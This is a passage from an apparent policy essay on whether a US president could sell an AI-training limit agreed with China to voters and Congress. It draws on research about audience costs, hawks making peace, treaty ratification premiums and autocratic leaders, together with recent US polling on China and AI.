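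Brutger also varied who proposed the settlement. He concludes that leaders can reduce or even eliminate the penalty for compromise by proposing the compromise themselves. *The Power of Compromise* extends this conclusion to economic disputes. In the investment experiment, a foreign company sued the United States for more than $15 billion, and the Obama administration first said it would fight the case until the arbitrators decided. It then settled for 20 per cent of the claim. Some respondents were told that the administration had proposed that figure, and others that the company had.

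Democratic respondents approved of compromise more than Republican respondents did, by 0.4 points in one experiment and 0.7 in another, on a scale from −3 to 3. Brutger infers that Republican presidents have more leeway to compromise, a version of the advantage often attributed to hawks.

These results are the best evidence that an American president can accept less than a full victory without being ruined for it. They apply imperfectly to AI, because the land in Brutger's military scenario belongs to somebody else, whereas an AI limit would require the United States to give up part of its own lead. Brutger also compares settling with making a threat and then doing nothing, a low standard that favours settling. Still, if a president demanded 75 per cent of the computing covered by an agreement and accepted 60, Brutger's findings imply that announcing 60 as an American proposal would be much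 better than accepting it as a Chinese one.

### Cooperation without a return

A deal can look respectable when a president signs it and foolish a year later, if the other side has taken the benefits and broken its promises. In *When Doves Cry*, Colaresi (2004) tested the expectation that leaders who offer cooperation to a rival and get none back lose office more often than those who take a harder line. He used data from 1950 to 1990 and event history methods, which estimate how a leader's risk of losing office changes with circumstances. He found strong evidence for this expectation and concluded that leaders have a domestic political reason to keep rivalries going.

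This is evidence of leaders actually losing power, which no survey can provide. But leaders do not choose to cooperate at random. A government in economic trouble might cooperate with a rival because it lacks the resources for a confrontation, and then lose office because of the economy. The data also end with the Cold War. They concern cooperation that the rival did not return, so they don't show that voters punish a leader whose rival keeps its word.

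An experiment in Britain helps with the first difficulty. Davies and Johns (2016), in *The domestic consequences of international over-cooperation*, asked people to judge how their government had handled a country that was acquiring nuclear weapons and seemed to threaten British security. The government either took a hawkish approach or offered the country an inducement to change its behaviour, and each approach succeeded in some versions of the scenario and failed in others. Successful policies were generally more popular than failed ones, but when policies failed, respondents forgave a hawkish government more readily than one that had offered an inducement.

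The difference matters most when success is uncertain. Suppose that any successful policy gains a president 4 points of approval, that failed pressure loses 4, and that a failed inducement loses 10. If each approach has a 60 per cent chance of success, pressure gains 0.8 points on average and the inducement loses 1.6. The inducement would need about a 77 per cent chance of success to match pressure. A president who cared only about approval would therefore often choose pressure even when an inducement was more likely to work.

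These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why inspection is useful in domestic politics as well as militarily. Proof that China is complying lets a president claim a success and answer opponents who tell voters that China is cheating. Promises about the military use of AI are especially hard to check, so a president who accepts them can easily be accused of trusting a rival for nothing.

### Seeming strong

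Voters may agree with a policy and still think less of the person who adopts it. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman calls this an issue-image tradeoff. Friedman (2022), *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, argues that voters cannot know which crises a president will face, so they look for personal qualities that would help in any of them. One such quality is strength, which he defines as a disposition to promote national interests vigorously and not to back down when challenged. Hawkish positions are an easy way to display it. He counts unwillingness to compromise with other countries as hawkish, along with readiness to use military means.

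Friedman began with American election surveys from 1980 to 2008, which asked 8,480 people about defence spending and about the candidates. In every election but one, the typical voter wanted to keep defence spending as it was. Yet when voters saw a difference between the candidates, they rated the one who would spend more as the stronger leader, by an average of 0.34 points on a four-point scale. They were also more likely to vote for that candidate, even after Friedman allowed for party, ideology and whether they agreed about spending. Perceived strength accounted for about half of this advantage, though the true figure could be anywhere from a quarter to all of it.

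Friedman then ran an experiment with 1,000 Americans in 2021. Each respondent rated invented candidates who took five foreign policy positions, drawn at random from 52. Respondents judged whether each candidate would promote American interests vigorously and whether the candidate would back down when an adversary challenged them. A candidate with five hawkish positions scored 0.41 points higher on strength than one with five dovish positions, a difference of more than half a standard deviation. But respondents agreed with hawkish candidates no more than with dovish ones. The hawkish position made a candidate look stronger on all 26 issues in the experiment. On Afghanistan, for example, keeping troops in the country made a candidate seem stronger, although respondents if anything tended to prefer withdrawal.

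John F. Kennedy's advisers reasoned the same way during the 1960 campaign. Only 22 per cent of Americans thought the country was spending too little on defence, yet Kennedy promised a military build-up. One adviser, Ithiel de Sola Pool, wrote that Kennedy's aim on foreign affairs should be "to enhance his image by demonstrating his knowledge and competence", because particular positions would not directly move many votes.

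If Friedman is right, elections could obstruct an AI limit even where voters are not hawkish about China, because a president who signed a limit that most voters wanted could still look weak and lose support. In *How The "Commander-in-Chief Test" Distorts the Politics of U.S. Foreign Policy*, an excerpt from his book, Friedman argues that this pressure leads presidents to avoid compromises that opponents could portray as backing down. He worries about the effect on relations with China if each new set of leaders goes a little further than the last.

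Defence positions affect perceived strength much less than party loyalty does. In the election surveys, a typical shift in how voters saw the candidates' defence positions changed the difference in perceived strength by 0.07 points, while a comparable shift in partisanship changed it by 0.51. A president whose party is loyal could probably withstand looking weaker over one agreement. Presidents can appear strong without being hawkish. President Biden said that withdrawing from Afghanistan showed a willingness to make hard decisions, although it also let critics say he had backed down. Voters associate tough bargaining with strength, so a president might prefer an AI limit with strict inspections to a milder one, because the inspections would show that China had made concessions.

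### When the rival proposes it

People can also value a compromise less, and so reject it, when they learn that an adversary proposed it. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) demonstrated it with real documents from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

Maoz and colleagues gave Israeli Jews a peace plan that Israelis had written. Those who believed it was Palestinian judged it less favourably than those who believed it came from their own government. A second study used a Palestinian plan, and both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs thought less of it when they believed it came from the other side. A third examined whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who they think wrote them. In an AI deal, for instance, "inspection at agreed sites" might sound to an American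 reader like a safeguard in an American draft and a loophole in a Chinese one.

A proposal can also look weak when it comes from a political opponent at home. In the second study, hawkish Israeli Jews saw a proposal from their own dovish government as relatively bad for their people and good for the Palestinians, while dovish Israeli Jews did not. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, also with Israeli-Jewish respondents, found that news of how the Palestinians had responded to an Israeli concession changed how people judged it. An American president who proposed an AI limit could therefore still face opposition from hawks at home, who may distrust the president or any text that Beijing has welcomed.

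Some of this suspicion is reasonable. Few voters can say whether a ceiling of 10^24 operations on a training run favours the United States or China, but they can guess that Beijing would not propose a limit that hurt it. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the limit favours China, and that Beijing would propose 80 per cent of the limits that favour it but only 40 per cent of those that do not. A voter who then learns that Beijing proposed this limit should raise the estimate from 50 to 67 per cent. But the Israeli respondents were shown the terms, and the label still affected their judgement.

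The experiments by Maoz and colleagues and by Brutger both give an American president a reason to make the proposal. The AI incident channel began as an American proposal, so the president could present it at home as an American idea. This approach is limited, because when both governments negotiate a text line by line, hawks on each side can find the other country's drafting in it.

### Two presidents, one limit

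Suppose two presidents, Reed and Cole, sign the same agreement with China in identical circumstances, except that Reed had vowed to win the AI race and Cole had not. The agreement limits the size of training runs for two years and lets each country inspect the other's data centres. American diplomats proposed it, although they had asked for more inspections than they got. The table gives an invented estimate of the approval each president loses by signing.

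| Complaint | Reed | Cole |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a public vow | 3 | 0 |
| Got fewer inspections than first demanded | 1 | 1 |
| China is not complying | 0 | 0 |
| Does not seem a strong leader | 4 | 4 |
| China proposed the limit | 0 | 0 |
| Total points lost | 8 | 5 |

Cole makes no promise and still loses 5 points of approval, so staying quiet doesn't protect a president from all damage. Reed loses 8, and only the extra 3 are an audience cost. Blaming the vow for all 8 would exaggerate its effect.

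The 3 points could still decide whether a president signs. Suppose that either president would lose 6 points by refusing the agreement, because many voters fear an unrestrained race. Cole then does better by signing, while Reed does better by refusing. If Reed can persuade voters that the limit locks in the American lead, and so fulfils the vow, he avoids losing the 3 points and can sign as well. If China had proposed the limit, and signing therefore lost each president another 3 points, both would refuse and the vow would make no difference. The complaint about compliance takes no points from either president on the day of signing, but it would hurt both if inspectors later caught China cheating.

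Snyder and Borghard would probably object to the first row. A candidate who vows to win the AI race is likely to have hawkish supporters, who would dislike the limit even if the candidate had made no vow. In real elections, then, Reed's extra loss might come from having hawkish supporters rather than from breaking the vow. An experiment could separate the two by describing the same president to everyone but mentioning the vow to only half of them.

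Friedman's evidence also complicates the table. Reed probably made the vow because it sounded strong, and may have gained more votes from it during the campaign than he or she would later lose by signing. A reputation for toughness might also reduce the 4 points that Reed loses for seeming weak.

By Schelling's logic, Reed's vow might also persuade China to allow more inspections than it would allow Cole. But Snyder and Borghard found that authoritarian governments do not perceive democratic audience costs as the theory requires. If Chinese officials regarded the vow as campaign talk, it would hurt Reed politically at home without persuading China to allow more inspections.

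## Why hawks can sell concessions that doves cannot, and why autocrats differ

Reed, the imaginary president who vowed to win the AI race, would lose support by breaking the vow, but a reputation for toughness might make the agreement itself easier to defend. Richard Nixon had built his career on anti-communism before he visited Mao Zedong's China in 1972 and began to repair relations with it. The visit gave rise to the saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that voters will accept a concession from a hawk that they would reject from a dove. An autocrat has no voters to persuade, so the saying may apply to only one side of a negotiation between the United States and China.

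### Why voters trust a hawk who makes peace

Presidents have intelligence reports and expert advisers, so they know more than voters about whether a rival will keep its word. Voters have to rely on what the president tells them. But they know that a dove likes agreements and might recommend one even when the evidence is poor, so they discount the dove's advice. A hawk dislikes making concessions to the rival, so when a hawk recommends one, voters can infer that the case for it was strong.

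Suppose voters think there is a 40 per cent chance that China would comply with an AI limit, and believe the president knows whether it would. They expect a dovish president to sign 90 per cent of the time if China would comply and 70 per cent of the time if it would cheat. They expect a hawkish president to sign 30 per cent of the time if China would comply and 3 per cent of the time if it would cheat. A dove's signature should then raise their estimate of Chinese compliance from 40 to 46 per cent, while a hawk's signature on the same text should raise it to 87 per cent.

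The economists Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) built a formal model of this reasoning in *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?* Each voter's ideal policy depends on their own leaning and on circumstances that affect everyone. In their example, Israel's debate over giving up land for peace, every voter becomes somewhat more dovish if a given concession becomes more likely to bring peace, though voters still disagree. Only the governing party can observe these circumstances. Its position also shifts with its internal politics, which are hidden from voters too, so voters never know how far a proposal reflects the circumstances.

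Moderate right-wing policies are more likely to come from the right, but extreme ones are more likely to come from the left, and the reverse is true of left-wing policies. By analogy, a dove might make a small change like setting up an AI incident channel as readily as a hawk would, but a hawk would be more likely to agree to a larger one like verified limits on training.

The model also requires that voters judge the policy before they see its results, as they would with most AI limits, and that reversals be uncommon. If hawks made peace every few years, voters would stop thinking of them as hawks, and the signal would lose its value. A later version of the paper, Cukierman and Tommasi (1997), shows that reversals are infrequent because they tend to follow extreme and unlikely circumstances.

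Hawks may also have an electoral motive to make peace. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, models two states that don't know each other's preferences and learn over two periods whether they can cooperate. He notes that diplomacy moves the leader of a hawkish party towards the political centre, where the median voter is. A dove who pursues diplomacy only confirms what voters already suspected.

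Voters could also suspect a president of bias about AI. A president who has warned for years that AI could end in disaster might want to slow American development whether or not China complied, so voters would have reason to discount that president's assurances about China, even if the president had always been a hawk. The most credible signatory would be hawkish on China and enthusiastic about AI, but few such people would want to sign.

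### What the experiments found

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used survey experiments to test whether hawks have this advantage at home. They found that hawks are better placed than doves to start a rapprochement, in which rivals establish better working relations. Respondents had more confidence in a rapprochement when a hawk pursued it, which supports Cukierman and Tommasi's argument about information. They were also more likely to regard a hawk who made peace as a moderate, which supports Schultz's point about the political centre.

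The advantage persisted whether the peace effort succeeded or failed. A hawkish reputation could therefore give a president some protection if China later broke an AI agreement.

A deal also needs a willing partner, and a hawk's reputation may put that partner off. In April and May 2021 the same two political scientists ran two more experiments, modelled largely on the earlier study, on how people respond to a foreign hawk who offers peace. American respondents read about a crisis in the Arctic in 2027, with Russia still not a democracy. The Russian president had a reputation for preferring either military or diplomatic solutions, depending on the version. He announced that he was closing some Arctic bases, and respondents said whether the United States should close some of its own.

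In one experiment, with 2,186 respondents, the United States had nine bases and Russia had seven. When a hawkish Russian leader closed one base, about 30 per cent of respondents wanted to close American bases in return. Support was 16 percentage points higher when the leader was a dove. In the other experiment, with 2,389 respondents, Russia had nine bases and the United States had seven. About 17 per cent wanted to close American bases in return when a hawk closed a single base. Support was less than 3 points higher for a dove, and the difference was not statistically significant.

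Respondents in both experiments thought the dove more sincere, by 31 points, but this hardly raised support when closing bases would have left the United States weaker in the region. In that experiment, support rose from 18 to 44 per cent when Russia closed seven of its nine bases and so gave up its local superiority. The researchers had expected a gesture that involved real sacrifice to help hawks catch up with doves, but found no evidence that it did.

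The United States leads in AI, so the first experiment is the closer parallel for American opinion. It suggests that a Chinese leader with a dovish reputation could make it easier for an American president to sell a deal at home. China's position is closer to that of the weaker side in the second experiment. If Chinese officials react as the American respondents did, an American offer that leaves China behind will win little support in Beijing, however sincere the president seems. The researchers expected people in other countries, including autocracies, to be similarly sceptical of foreign hawks, but they surveyed only Americans.

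### What a dove has to pay

Doves also get arms treaties approved, which the saying "only Nixon could go to China" does not explain. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), argue that a dove could have gone to China too, but would have had to give up more to do it. Their model has three American players: a president, the senator whose vote decides ratification, and a legislator who specialises in defence and can endorse the treaty. The president and the specialist know whether the rival will comply, but the deciding senator does not.

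Each player's payoff depends on m, the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military, and f, the share that the rival spends:

(1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

The first part is what remains for everything else. The fraction m/(m + f) is the American share of whatever the two countries are competing over, and g, which is high for hawks, is the weight a politician gives that share.

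Suppose both countries spend 25 per cent, and a treaty would cut both to 9 per cent. The table gives each player's payoff for invented values of g.

| Player | g | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| Deciding senator | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Hawkish president | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.63 | 1.29 |

If both countries cut military spending, everyone gains 0.16. If the rival cheats, the hawkish president loses 0.18 and the senator loses 0.08, but the dovish president still gains 0.01, having wanted to spend less on the military anyway. The dove would therefore sign in either case, so the senator learns nothing about the rival from the signature. The senator should reject the dove's treaty unless he or she already thinks the rival is at least 32 per cent likely to comply. A hawk would sign only if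 the rival was going to comply, so the senator can safely approve the hawk's treaty.

The defence specialist can solve the dove's problem, but may want a concession in return. Suppose the specialist is as hawkish as the hawkish president, belongs to the opposition party, and gains 0.20 from denying the dove a victory. If the rival will comply, the treaty itself is worth 0.16 to the specialist, so a concession worth 0.04 is enough to win an endorsement. If the rival will cheat, the specialist would need a concession worth 0.38. The dove can concede 0.04 for a treaty that brings a gain of 0.16, but would never concede 0.38 for one that brings 0.01. The senator can therefore trust the endorsement even while knowing that the dove made a concession to get it, because the concession was small.

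What a president offers in return for the specialist's support is the ratification premium. Kreps and colleagues expect it to consist mainly of extra military effort in areas the treaty does not cover. A favour unrelated to defence, such as a bridge in the specialist's home state, would look improper and undermine the claim that the treaty was safe.

### The Moscow Treaty and New START

Two treaties with Russia illustrate the difference. President George W. Bush signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty, in 2002. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads and relied on inspections under an older treaty. Senator John Kerry called it exceptionally flimsy, but the Senate approved it unanimously.

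President Barack Obama signed New START in 2010. Its limit of 1,550 warheads was lower than the Moscow Treaty's, but New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so by some counts the Moscow Treaty made deeper cuts. Obama's officials expected easy ratification but ended up having at least thirty exchanges with Senator Jon Kyl, the Republican whom colleagues treated as their negotiator. Obama promised $80 billion for modernising nuclear weapons when he sent the treaty to the Senate, and added $4.1 billion after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 elections. Kyl still withdrew his support. The administration kept the funding offer and won over another Republican, Bob Corker, along with prominent former Republican officials. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

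Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have asked legislators to trust him, while they did not trust Obama to have made the best deal. That is the credibility gap the model describes. But other things had also changed between the two treaties: Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, American politics had become more partisan, and New START contained a new inspection system for senators to examine. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that hawkishness and partisanship have the same effect in their model and are hard to tell apart in practice. If Republicans mainly wanted to deny Obama a victory, a hawkish Democrat would also have had to give senators something in return for ratification.

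Demands for support can also grow beyond what a president can meet. In 1979 Senator Sam Nunn, a defence expert from President Jimmy Carter's own party, offered to support the SALT II treaty with the Soviet Union in return for larger defence budgets. Carter had requested a real increase of 3 per cent, but Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4 to 5 per cent. On 12 December Carter announced an increase of about 4 per cent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty because no defence budget could now convince senators that the treaty was safe.

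Voters played a small part in these bargains. In a December 2010 survey, 83 per cent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about New START. The treaties are therefore good evidence that a dovish president needs the support of hawkish legislators, but weaker evidence that elections create that need.

### The premium for an AI agreement

A dovish president who wanted a verified limit on AI training would probably need hawkish endorsers too. Support from someone like Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who favours both tighter export controls and some kind of agreement with China, would reassure sceptics. A senator with access to intelligence on Chinese data centres could have even more influence.

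More people might want something in return for supporting an AI agreement than for supporting a nuclear treaty. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups take part directly in debates over arms control, while many do in debates over trade agreements. These groups give legislators a source of information other than the president, which reduces the president's advantage, and they add to the number of people the president has to satisfy. AI companies and their investors have a lot of money at stake in any limit on training, so an AI agreement would resemble a trade agreement in this respect.

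What a leader gives domestic opponents in return for supporting an agreement could determine whether it slows the competition at all. In nuclear arms control, Kreps and colleagues found that military increases outside a treaty partly offset the cuts inside it. A dove who signs a treaty with deeper cuts can even end up with a larger total military effort than a more moderate president would. But spending on submarines or missile factories does not by itself raise the number of warheads a treaty allows.

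Spending on computing would do more to weaken an AI limit. Hawks might ask for more American chip factories and data centres to protect the national lead, and the president could reply that the agreement restricts training runs, not chips. Suppose a banned training run would take one million chips six months. If the premium paid for another million, the same run would take roughly three months, so China would have half as long to notice a violation and respond. China would then have good reason to build more data centres too. Money for military AI would intensify the competition more directly, unless the agreement covered military systems.

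Other ways to win over hawks would do less harm. A president could offer them better protection of American models against theft, or more intelligence on Chinese data centres. Both address their fear that China will cheat, and neither adds computing power. Extra conventional weapons would move the competition into another field, which might be acceptable if AI is the greater danger. Tighter chip export controls would appeal to many hawks and cost the budget little, but much of the burden would fall on China, which might abandon the deal.

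The model of Kreps and colleagues does not let the rival anticipate the payment and withdraw. They found that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the increases Carter and Obama offered. Beijing might be more likely to object if the premium were extra AI computing. A president could try to avoid the bargaining by making an executive agreement, but would still need Congress for any laws or money it required.

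### Where voters have no say

The arguments so far concern elected leaders. Goldfien extends them to autocrats, and his account is the closest in the scholarly literature to describing the asymmetry between American and Chinese leaders. He argues that a leader who makes peace with a rival must be able to deliver it at home and willing to pursue it abroad. Hawks are better able to deliver it because voters believe them, while doves are more willing to pursue it. How accountable a leader is to voters determines which advantage matters more.

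In a democracy, a dove's willingness is of little use if voters reject the result. In an autocracy, voters cannot reject it, so their doubts about the dove no longer matter. The hawk's special credibility is then worth little, and the dove's wish for peace becomes decisive. Goldfien summarises the prospects for rapprochement in a two-by-two table:

| Leader | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
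| Dove | Low: wants peace but struggles to persuade voters | High: wants peace and need not persuade voters |
| Hawk | High: can persuade voters, if willing to try | Low: could impose peace but seldom wants it |

The best pairing is therefore a hawk who leads a democracy and a dove who leads an autocracy. Each should prefer the other. Mao told Nixon that he preferred rightists, who could do what the left only talked about. The elected leader wants a partner who will reciprocate concessions. The Arctic experiments suggest that an autocratic dove can also make peace more popular with the elected leader's voters.

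Goldfien tests the theory on the end of the Cold War and on the peace between Egypt and Israel. He classified leaders by the views they held before taking office and early in their time in power, to avoid judging them by the peace they later made.

Ronald Reagan entered politics as an anti-communist and attacked the relaxation of tensions with Moscow as a "one-way street". Jimmy Carter, whom Goldfien classes as a dove, had come to fear that negotiating with the Soviet Union left him open to being called soft on communism. Public approval of Carter's Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, while approval of Reagan's rose when he began to engage with Moscow.

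Elected doves often appoint hawks to reassure the public, but Mikhail Gorbachev made no effort to seem tough. He removed Andrei Gromyko, the long-serving foreign minister, and surrounded himself with officials who wanted cooperation. Goldfien found no evidence that Reagan feared Soviet public opinion would stop Gorbachev from keeping his promises.

Gorbachev also saw the value of Reagan's reputation. In July 1986 Nixon, by then out of office, advised him to negotiate with Reagan rather than wait for a more dovish successor. Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty in 1987 that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. After Reagan's death, Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality had been that the American people trusted him.

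Menachem Begin had a reputation as a "superhawk" when he became Israel's prime minister in 1977. When he agreed to return the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt, many Israelis reasoned that if even Begin accepted this, the country had no alternative. Just before parliament voted on the Camp David accords, 75 per cent of the public supported them.

Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had been seeking a settlement since he took power in 1970. Several of his foreign ministers and senior aides resigned during the peace process, and he carried on without them. Security men broke up student protests against his visit to Jerusalem in 1977. Sadat often found Begin exasperating, but he thought a strong Israeli leader was more likely to make peace than a friendly one.

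The two cases differ in ways that support the argument. Egypt and Israel were neighbours with a territorial dispute, unlike the United States and the Soviet Union. Soviet power was declining, while Egypt had recently become a more equal opponent for Israel. Senior party figures could constrain Gorbachev, whereas Sadat ruled personally. Because the same pairing produced peace in both cases, none of these factors can easily explain both results.

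### What two successes cannot show

Both of Goldfien's cases paired a hawk with a dove, the combination the theory favours, and both ended in peace. They can show how such a pair made peace, but not how often such pairs fail or how often other pairs succeed. Goldfien recognises this and suggests that researchers examine every rivalry, of which there have been several dozen or more than a hundred, depending on the dataset.

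Kreps and colleagues list fifteen major US arms control treaties with Moscow since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, and Congress approved them all. Democrats signed six, of which the Senate approved four. The higher Republican approval rate fits the hawk's advantage, but the difference is not statistically significant, and party is only an approximate measure of hawkishness.

Hawks also seldom want the deals they could sell. In the earlier example about Chinese compliance, the hawkish president signs about 14 times in 100 and the dovish president 78 times. If voters accept every deal the hawk signs and only a quarter of the dove's, the dove still brings more agreements into force, about 20 against 14. China would keep about 12 of the hawk's 14 agreements and 9 of the dove's 20. A country that elects a hawk may therefore get fewer agreements but more that the other side keeps. With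 slightly different numbers, the dove would get more of both.

Similarly, in the model of Kreps and colleagues, the presidents who can easily get a treaty ratified are moderates and moderate hawks. A president who is hawkish enough will not offer the minimum that the rival requires, so no treaty is possible. An American hawk on China might therefore have the credibility to sign a limit on AI but never do so. Donald Trump's dealings with Xi are one test of whether a president with a tough reputation both can sell an AI agreement and wants one.

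Some leaders are hard to classify as hawks or doves. Cukierman and Tommasi describe Sadat as a hawk who made peace, because he had launched a relatively effective war against Israel in 1973. Goldfien describes him as a dove because he sought peace before and after the war. Sadat's early contacts with American officials support Goldfien, but if Cukierman and Tommasi are right, his case shows an autocratic hawk making peace, which is unlikely under Goldfien's theory. Mao, Nixon's negotiating partner, raises the same difficulty, because he had fought the United States in Korea and few people would call him a dove. Goldfien's theory concerns probabilities, so exceptions don't necessarily refute it, but this exception is the best-known rapprochement between the United States and China.

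The Arctic experiments support Goldfien's expectation that Americans respond better to an autocratic dove than to an autocratic hawk, but they did not test his claim that autocrats prefer to deal with an elected hawk. A Chinese official might value an American hawk's ability to deliver concessions and still doubt that the hawk is sincere.

### Why regime elites might not replace voters

An autocrat may still have to satisfy regime elites, but Goldfien argues that this does not give hawkish autocrats the advantage that hawks have in democracies. That advantage exists because leaders know more than the people who judge them. Regime elites are usually experienced in foreign affairs, and autocrats often rely on them for information. These elites can assess a deal themselves and don't need to infer its quality from the leader's reputation.

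If this argument is correct, it implies only that elites find a dovish autocrat no less credible than a hawkish one. Elites who understand a deal perfectly may still oppose it because they value military strength more than the leader does. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, the specialist knows everything the president knows but still demands compensation. Even Nixon agreed to new submarines and bombers to win his military chiefs' support for the first SALT agreements, although he wanted most of those weapons himself. A Chinese leader might also have to compensate the armed forces for an AI limit, and that compensation could feed the competition, as it could in the United States.

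Gorbachev and Sadat both overrode hawks while making peace, but soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981 and hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991, so neither case settles how much freedom an autocratic dove has.

Several kinds of evidence would count against Goldfien's view of elites. Records might show that an autocratic dove appointed hawks to reassure the party or the army, as elected doves do to reassure voters. Elites might have accepted terms from a hawk that they had refused from a dove. Foreign negotiators might have avoided a dovish autocrat because they doubted he could control his generals. If such cases were common, hawks in autocracies would also have an advantage over doves in selling concessions, but to elites rather than voters.

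The elites may also know less about AI than about older weapons. A general who can judge a limit on missiles may be unable to say whether a ceiling on training runs hurts China more than the United States. If the leader has better technical advice than the people who could remove him, he again knows more than they do about whether a deal is good. A Chinese leader with a hawkish reputation might then find it easier than a dove to persuade the party and the army to accept an AI limit.

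## How hawkish American politics is on China and AI

A hawkish president can win support for a deal with China more easily than a dove only if the people judging the deal distrust China. Premise 2 assumes this distrust. But in 2026 the president's domestic audiences disagreed about China. Most voters preferred cooperation, many members of Congress wanted tighter restrictions, and the chipmaker Nvidia wanted to sell China more chips.

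### What voters think of China

Most Americans dislike China, but fewer do than three years ago. Silver and Clancy (2026), in *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, report that 27 per cent of adults had a favourable opinion of China in March 2026, up from 14 per cent in 2023. Gallup's *Americans' Views of Canada, Great Britain Drop to New Lows* (2026) shows a similar rise, from 15 per cent in 2023 to 34 per cent in February 2026. Gallup's higher figure may partly reflect its use of telephone interviews, in which people seem to judge China more kindly. When the Pew Research Center polled both ways in spring 2020, 27 per cent were favourable by telephone and 19 per cent online.

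People can dislike a country without wanting a confrontation with it. In January 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 8,512 adults whether, on balance, they thought of China as a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States. Sixty per cent chose competitor and 10 per cent chose partner. Another 28 per cent chose enemy, down from 42 per cent in 2024.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, comes closer to separating hawks from doves by asking respondents whether they prefer friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively limiting the growth of its power. In 2024 only 40 per cent chose cooperation. That share rose to 53 per cent in July 2025, according to the Council's *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025). By July 2026 it had reached 57 per cent, with 40 per cent for limiting China's power, according to *As Fears of China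 Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026).

The parties differ widely, as the table shows. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

| Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, January 2026 | China is an enemy | 28% | 14% | 44% |
| Gallup, February 2026 | Favourable opinion of China | 34% | 42% | 18% |
| Pew, March 2026 | Favourable opinion of China | 27% | 34% | 18% |
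| Chicago Council, July 2025 | Cooperate rather than limit China's power | 53% | 66% | 33% |
| Chicago Council, July 2025 | Ban sales of sensitive technology to China | 68% | 56% | 83% |

Republicans also disagree among themselves, by faction and by age. In the July 2026 survey, 63 per cent of those who identified with Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement wanted to limit China's power, while 57 per cent of other Republicans preferred cooperation. MAGA supporters made up 61 per cent of Republicans, so at most about 45 per cent of all Republicans could have favoured cooperation. That would still be a clear rise from 33 per cent a year earlier. In Pew's January survey, 55 per cent of Republicans aged 50 and over called China an enemy, compared with 32 per cent of younger ones.

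These attitudes can change quickly. The share of Americans who called China an enemy fell from 35 to 25 per cent between January and spring 2022, then rose to 38 per cent a year later. Young people's friendlier views could also reverse, since they have shifted so much in a year. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* reports that support for cooperation among the youngest adults rose from 38 to 59 per cent between 2024 and 2025. A president could begin negotiating an AI limit with public support and lose it before the text was ready.

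### Technology is the exception

Voters are more hawkish about technology than about China in general. In 2025, most Americans preferred cooperation with China, but 68 per cent wanted to prohibit American companies from selling it sensitive high-tech products. Among Democrats, 56 per cent still supported a ban, down from 78 per cent a year earlier.

In the same survey, 62 per cent of respondents said avoiding a military conflict was a very important goal for relations with China, and 58 per cent said the same of keeping the American technological edge. Democrats put avoiding conflict first, while Republicans put the technological edge first. An AI limit might serve one goal at the expense of the other, so its popularity could depend on whether voters see it as arms control or as giving up a lead.

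A newer survey, from September and October 2026, found a similar division. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026) summarises the results from Brookings' *How do Americans see China?* (2026). Americans of all parties wanted to avoid a war and thought China wanted to replace the United States as the dominant power. Most Democrats considered cooperation on shared problems such as arms control very important. Republicans were uncomfortable with the prospect of China equalling American power, and a limit on AI that let China catch up could lead to roughly that.

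Fewer people seem to think they would suffer personally if China gained more power than the United States. In a poll that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) published in January, 62 per cent of respondents said their own lives would not get worse, though most Republicans thought theirs would.

Hawkish voters can also accept a specific bargain. In the 2025 Chicago Council survey, 67 per cent of Republicans supported higher tariffs on Chinese goods, but 63 per cent of Republicans also supported lowering tariffs if China reduced its trade surplus with the United States. They apparently liked pressure on China but would ease it in return for a concession. If they think about AI in the same way, their general hostility to China does not reliably predict how they would judge a limit on AI that also bound China.

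### The public wish for slower AI

Refusing an AI agreement could also be unpopular. Most adults think AI is developing too fast, according to AP-NORC's October 2026 poll of the same name. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, reports that Pew found the same view among 68 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports that half of Americans consider AI a critical threat to the country's vital interests over the next decade. In July 2026, 41 per cent said the same of China's territorial ambitions.

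If a president turned down a workable limit, opponents could therefore plausibly accuse the White House of letting a dangerous race continue. The accusation would be most effective if China had publicly accepted the terms.

But people who want slower AI do not necessarily want a treaty with China. Some may prefer American laws on children's use of chatbots or on data centres. Others may want AI to slow down everywhere but doubt that China would comply. An international limit with inspections would suit the second group better than a purely American law, because China would have to slow down too.

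Separate polls on China and AI cannot show how many voters both think AI is moving too fast and favour cooperation with China. If about 63 per cent hold the first view and 57 per cent the second, the share who hold both could be anything from 20 to 57 per cent. A president seeking an agreement could therefore have anything from a narrow base of support to a majority.

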